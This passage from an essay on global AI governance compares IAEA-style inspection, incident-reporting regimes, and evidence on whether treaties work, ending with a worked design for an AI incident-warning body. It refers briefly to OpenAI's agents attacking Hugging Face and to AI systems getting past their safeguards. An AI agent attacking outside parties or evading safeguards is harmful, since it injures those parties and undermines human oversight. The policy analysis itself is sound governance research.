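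Baker has a good answer to the claim that AI leaves inspectors nothing physical to check. Afina and Lewis themselves accept that training can require supercomputers. Baker's approach is best suited to an agreement that limits the size of training runs, because inspectors would measure computing power. It wouldn't stop people from copying a finished system or show whether that system is safe. For example, an inspector who had counted every chip in OpenAI's data centres would have learned little about what its agents were going to do to Hugging Face.

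Drexel and Depp think that even if an IAEA for AI worked technically, such intense oversight would probably be too difficult to negotiate. Wasil is a little more hopeful, because he doesn't think an agreement has to last forever. If it held for even ten years, researchers could use the time to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

### Who wanted such an agency in late 2026?

By the second half of 2026, many leaders were calling for international oversight of AI, but few of the most prominent calls were for a copy of the IAEA. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN Secretary-General, came close in September when she said states should regulate AI like nuclear weapons. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reports that she urged the United States and China to reach an agreement, without naming an agency. A week later, more than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, called for mandatory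 safety testing and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the 2023 proposal for an authority with powers of inspection. This time he asked for common standards to measure capabilities and risks, and fast reporting of incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on verification, asking for systems that would let states assess frontier AI and check that others were keeping their commitments. He also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on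 using AI to develop biological weapons.

At a UN Security Council meeting on AI, governments disagreed about who should regulate it. France, which chaired the meeting, wanted states to write rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). Russia said that each state should decide its own controls. China called for shared global governance, and the United States rejected international controls (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). The American position is the biggest obstacle to an inspection agency, because so many of the companies the agency would inspect are American.

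Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is sceptical about governing AI globally. He said in a July interview that the world of algorithms is so complex that it is almost impossible to cover what is happening in Russia, China and the United States together (RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He would rather have some common criteria and work with leading companies on minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with the Russian nuclear company Rosatom. In October, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy called an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

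Both men were talking about AI as a whole. Their objections are weaker against an agency that would monitor only the largest data centres, which is roughly what Baker has in mind.

In November, Guterres asked countries to develop an inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing them.

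### Emergency response

The Financial Stability Board looks for weaknesses in the world's financial system and recommends fixes. It can't give orders to a bank, but the national authorities that belong to it can.

Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board would similarly work through national regulators. It would also try to stop technology companies from moving their legal home to another country to escape strict rules, and it might block uploads of highly dangerous open-source AI. That last power goes well beyond the Financial Stability Board's. The comparison also depends on national authorities already having enough power over AI companies, and they often have less than they do over banks.

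Parts of the emergency response model have become more popular since 2023. Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked the Security Council for some form of shared incident reporting. Incident reporting requires much less trust than inspections, since a government can report an accident without opening its laboratories to foreigners. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the United States and China had reached a narrow deal on AI incidents by the end of September 2026, even though they couldn't agree on global governance.

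## How far can a past institution guide the design of a new one?

Copying an older institution makes sense only if that institution works, and Maas and Villalobos admit that they don't always assess whether the institutions in their seven models achieve their aims. They also found that most proposals for AI institutions were vague about the features a new body would need. They suggest five directions for further research: how effective the models are, treaties that create no institution, types of institution they left out, which functions a single body could combine, and where states could negotiate or host a new organisation.

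Later authors have mostly taken up the question of effectiveness, usually by studying fewer institutions in more depth.

### What later surveys add

In its interim report of December 2023, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI named several older institutions as examples but didn't analyse how well they worked. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) tried to fill that gap in *AI Global Governance*, written for two civil society groups, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Non-profit Law. They sorted 17 mechanisms by function, looked for good and bad effects on human rights, and asked what had caused those effects. For example, they checked whether people harmed by a decision can appeal, and who pays for the institution. They had little time, so they relied mainly on reports by campaigners, journalists and academics, plus a few interviews.

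Canales and colleagues' approach makes FATF look less attractive as a model. They object that its focus on punishment disproportionately harms developing countries and vulnerable groups. An AI body that copied FATF's way of applying pressure could do similar harm, even if it got states to follow its rules.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements by purpose, powers, governance and a case of non-compliance. The cases of non-compliance are the most revealing. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that defectors later exposed. A state can also withdraw inspection rights, as Russia did when it stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022, six months before suspending its participation.

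States modeled one institution in the comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, on the IAEA. They copied the IAEA's dependence on the Security Council as well as its inspections.

Microsoft invited people who had studied or worked in institutions such as ICAO, CERN and the IAEA to a workshop, and published their case studies in 2024. Its executives concluded that identifying the functions AI governance needs matters more than finding the best analogue. Microsoft has an interest in this answer because it sells AI, and several bodies with separate functions might constrain it less than one powerful inspectorate. However, Canales and colleagues also sort institutions by function, as Maas and Villalobos had done in 2023, so the conclusion doesn't depend on trusting Microsoft.

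A survey should check an institution's recent record as well as its rules. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents the WTO's binding dispute settlement as a source of ideas for AI. But when it was published, the WTO's appeals body had been unable to hear cases for almost six years because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

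### What can an unlike case teach?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) argues that history can be useful even when two technologies are as different as AI and nuclear weapons. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, and found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz describes the keywords and inclusion rules, so another researcher could repeat much of the search, which isn't possible with the 2023 survey. But Hatz covers only one field.

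Hatz finds three uses for an unlike case:

- **Concepts.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries don't try to dominate through superintelligence because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure.
- **Warnings.** Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. Ord concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work until the last moment, because rivals would probably be close behind.
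- **Bolder options.** Between 1944 and 1951, influential people seriously discussed giving an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. This makes it easier to discuss equally ambitious plans for AI.

Concepts drawn from past institutions still need to be checked against evidence about AI. For example, deterrence through sabotage only works if countries can tell what their rivals are building and can damage it. Nuclear history can't show whether countries could detect and damage a rival's AI project.

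Using a past failure as a warning requires knowing its cause, which is hard to establish from a single case. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also point to Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. A fairer offer might work for AI if unfair terms were the main problem, but it might not if Cold War rivalry would have defeated any plan.

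The radical proposals of the 1940s show that leaders can take such ideas seriously, but they don't show that states will accept them. Hatz acknowledges most of these limits, including the lack of counterfactuals and possible biases in the historical record.

Surveys of institutions are also biased toward those that survived, though Maas and Villalobos list a few that states never built, such as the Atomic Development Authority and early plans for international control of military aviation. Anyone who studies only survivors can mistake a common feature for a cause of success, since failed institutions may have had it too. ICAO, for example, replaced a commission from 1919 that the United States never joined. A designer would learn more about how to bring in a major power by comparing the two than by studying ICAO alone.

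Hatz is right that a case unlike AI can help, but it mostly supplies ideas that researchers then have to test against the facts about AI.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of single cases by studying many treaties at once. Steven Hoffman and colleagues did this over ten years. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They combined the estimates statistically and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022.

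In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that only treaties on trade and finance had consistently achieved their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In these fields, treaties seemed to do better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Rules on transparency, oversight and complaints made no detectable difference.

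These results give some support to Trager and colleagues' plan to restrict trade with countries that don't regulate AI properly. They are less encouraging for proposals that rely on states to report on themselves.

The evidence is still fairly weak. States choose which treaties to join and how strict to make them, so an association between enforcement and better outcomes doesn't prove that enforcement caused the improvement. Poirier and Hoffman also say that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them well enough. And an average can hide individual successes. Many experts consider the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, one of the most successful international agreements.

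*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of 20 years of research, helps explain such differences. Some researchers call a problem "benign" when states want the same outcome, and more "malign" the more their interests diverge. They consider ozone a benign problem for the European Community, which met its targets quickly. A treaty's design deserves less credit if its members already wanted to do what it required. Before copying a successful institution, researchers should therefore check how much its members disagreed.

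### Who has the power to build a new institution?

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that institutional design can't be separated from the distribution of power. The essay reviews Maas's 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, in which Maas examines how AI changes society, how it disrupts governance, and how overlapping institutions interact. Chesterman criticizes Maas for repeatedly writing about what "we" should do without explaining why the people with power would do it.

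A few companies decide what AI systems to build, how fast, and when to release them, though governments can still control markets and the export of advanced chips. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed to keeping their digital laws in line with human rights law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

Governments largely controlled dangerous nuclear technology when they founded the IAEA, so an agreement between governments covered most of the people who mattered. An AI agency with the same rules would also need governments that can control their own companies. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the IAEA, and it also applies to Chesterman's earlier proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency.

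Chesterman also thinks that major changes to international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA "emerged from the shadows of Hiroshima and Nagasaki". Chesterman mentions the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action, but sees even less willingness to cooperate on AI than on climate change.

The IAEA is a weaker example than it seems. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich says it is too simple to think that the shock of the atomic bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. States took more than a decade to create the agency, and Eisenhower's proposal was partly meant to make nuclear technology look legitimate and to shape the new world order. Röhrlich adds that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not necessarily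 the most reliable. This history casts doubt on Chesterman's point about crises but supports his point about power.

Maas partly answers this by declining to offer a blueprint, since AI, law and politics may all change before anyone could carry it out. Maas also criticises policymakers for "shallow analogies to past technologies or legacy institutions". In Maas's view, governance can develop from many overlapping institutions without a single designer. The 2023 survey notes that a body like the IAEA depends on supporting treaties and on states having reasons to take part. Neither work explains how to give the United States, China or the leading companies a reason to join.

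The survey is more useful in preparing for crises, because governments can act faster if somebody has already worked out the options. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, states agreed a convention on reporting such accidents. The negotiators could start from guidelines the IAEA had published the year before.

### A worked example: warnings about AI incidents

That convention could be useful for designing a body that warns states of serious AI incidents. The six steps below illustrate how a researcher might use the survey for this purpose. Maas and Villalobos don't set out such a procedure.

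The first step is to define what the body does. It would pass on warnings, but wouldn't punish anyone or run the emergency response. Canales and colleagues similarly suggest setting up monitoring first and adding a response mechanism later. The body should also probably cover only incidents that could cause serious harm in another country. The World Internet Conference, using OECD data, counts about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, a body that reported every incident would send governments more than 20 warnings a day, and they would soon ignore it.

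Next, the researcher lists analogues from the survey, which include the WHO's emergency declarations, a UN early warning system for food safety, and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The nuclear convention and the WHO procedure are the closest matches because both require a government to report a danger on its territory that could cross a border.

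The third step is to describe their rules. The WHO procedure is part of the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding.

| | 1986 nuclear convention | WHO procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must report | An accident whose radiation could cross a border and endanger another state | An event that may become an international health emergency |
| Deadline | Immediately | Within 24 hours of assessing the event |
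| Who receives the report | The IAEA and states that may be affected | The WHO |
| Use of unofficial reports | No formal procedure | The WHO can ask a state to verify them |
| Who declares an emergency | Nobody | The WHO's director-general, with advice from experts |
| Penalty for staying silent | None | None |

A government must report a health event if at least two of four conditions hold: the impact is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Governments must report a few diseases in any case.

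The fourth step is to find the conditions these rules rely on. Nuclear accidents usually happen at large sites that governments already supervise, and other countries can detect the radiation. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. Disease outbreaks are also hard to hide for long, because doctors talk to each other and patients travel. In both fields, a government that stays silent risks being found out.

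The researcher then checks how well the past institution worked. The nuclear convention has had few major tests, so it's hard to tell how much it changes what governments do. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. Canales and colleagues criticise the IAEA for responding too slowly to the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Their criticism is a stronger argument against using the IAEA as a model for emergency response than against a duty to notify.

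The WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from public information and asked China to verify it. Its expert committee was divided when it met in January, and the director-general declared an emergency on the 30th. Many governments still did little until March. A faster declaration might have helped, but the WHO couldn't make countries act on it.

Hoffman considers the finding about enforcement relevant to the International Health Regulations. However, the penalties for not reporting an outbreak would have to outweigh the harm a country expects from reporting one. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries quickly banned flights from southern Africa. An AI body could make reporting more attractive by offering technical help, much as the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation support peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry.

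The last step is to decide what carries over to AI. A short list of questions like the WHO's could help governments decide which incidents to report. The power to follow up unofficial reports would be even more valuable, since a victim such as Hugging Face may know about an attack before any government does.

Other features carry over less well. There is no equivalent of a radiation detector for an AI system that misbehaves inside a company's own network. Sharing the details of an incident can also be dangerous, because explaining how an AI system got past its safeguards might help someone cause another incident, whereas reporting a radiation leak doesn't. The body could send every state a brief warning and give the technical details only to those who need them to fix the problem.

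The biggest difference is that a company will often know about an AI incident before its government does. A duty on states to report would achieve little unless each state required its companies to report incidents to it, and this matters most in the United States and China.
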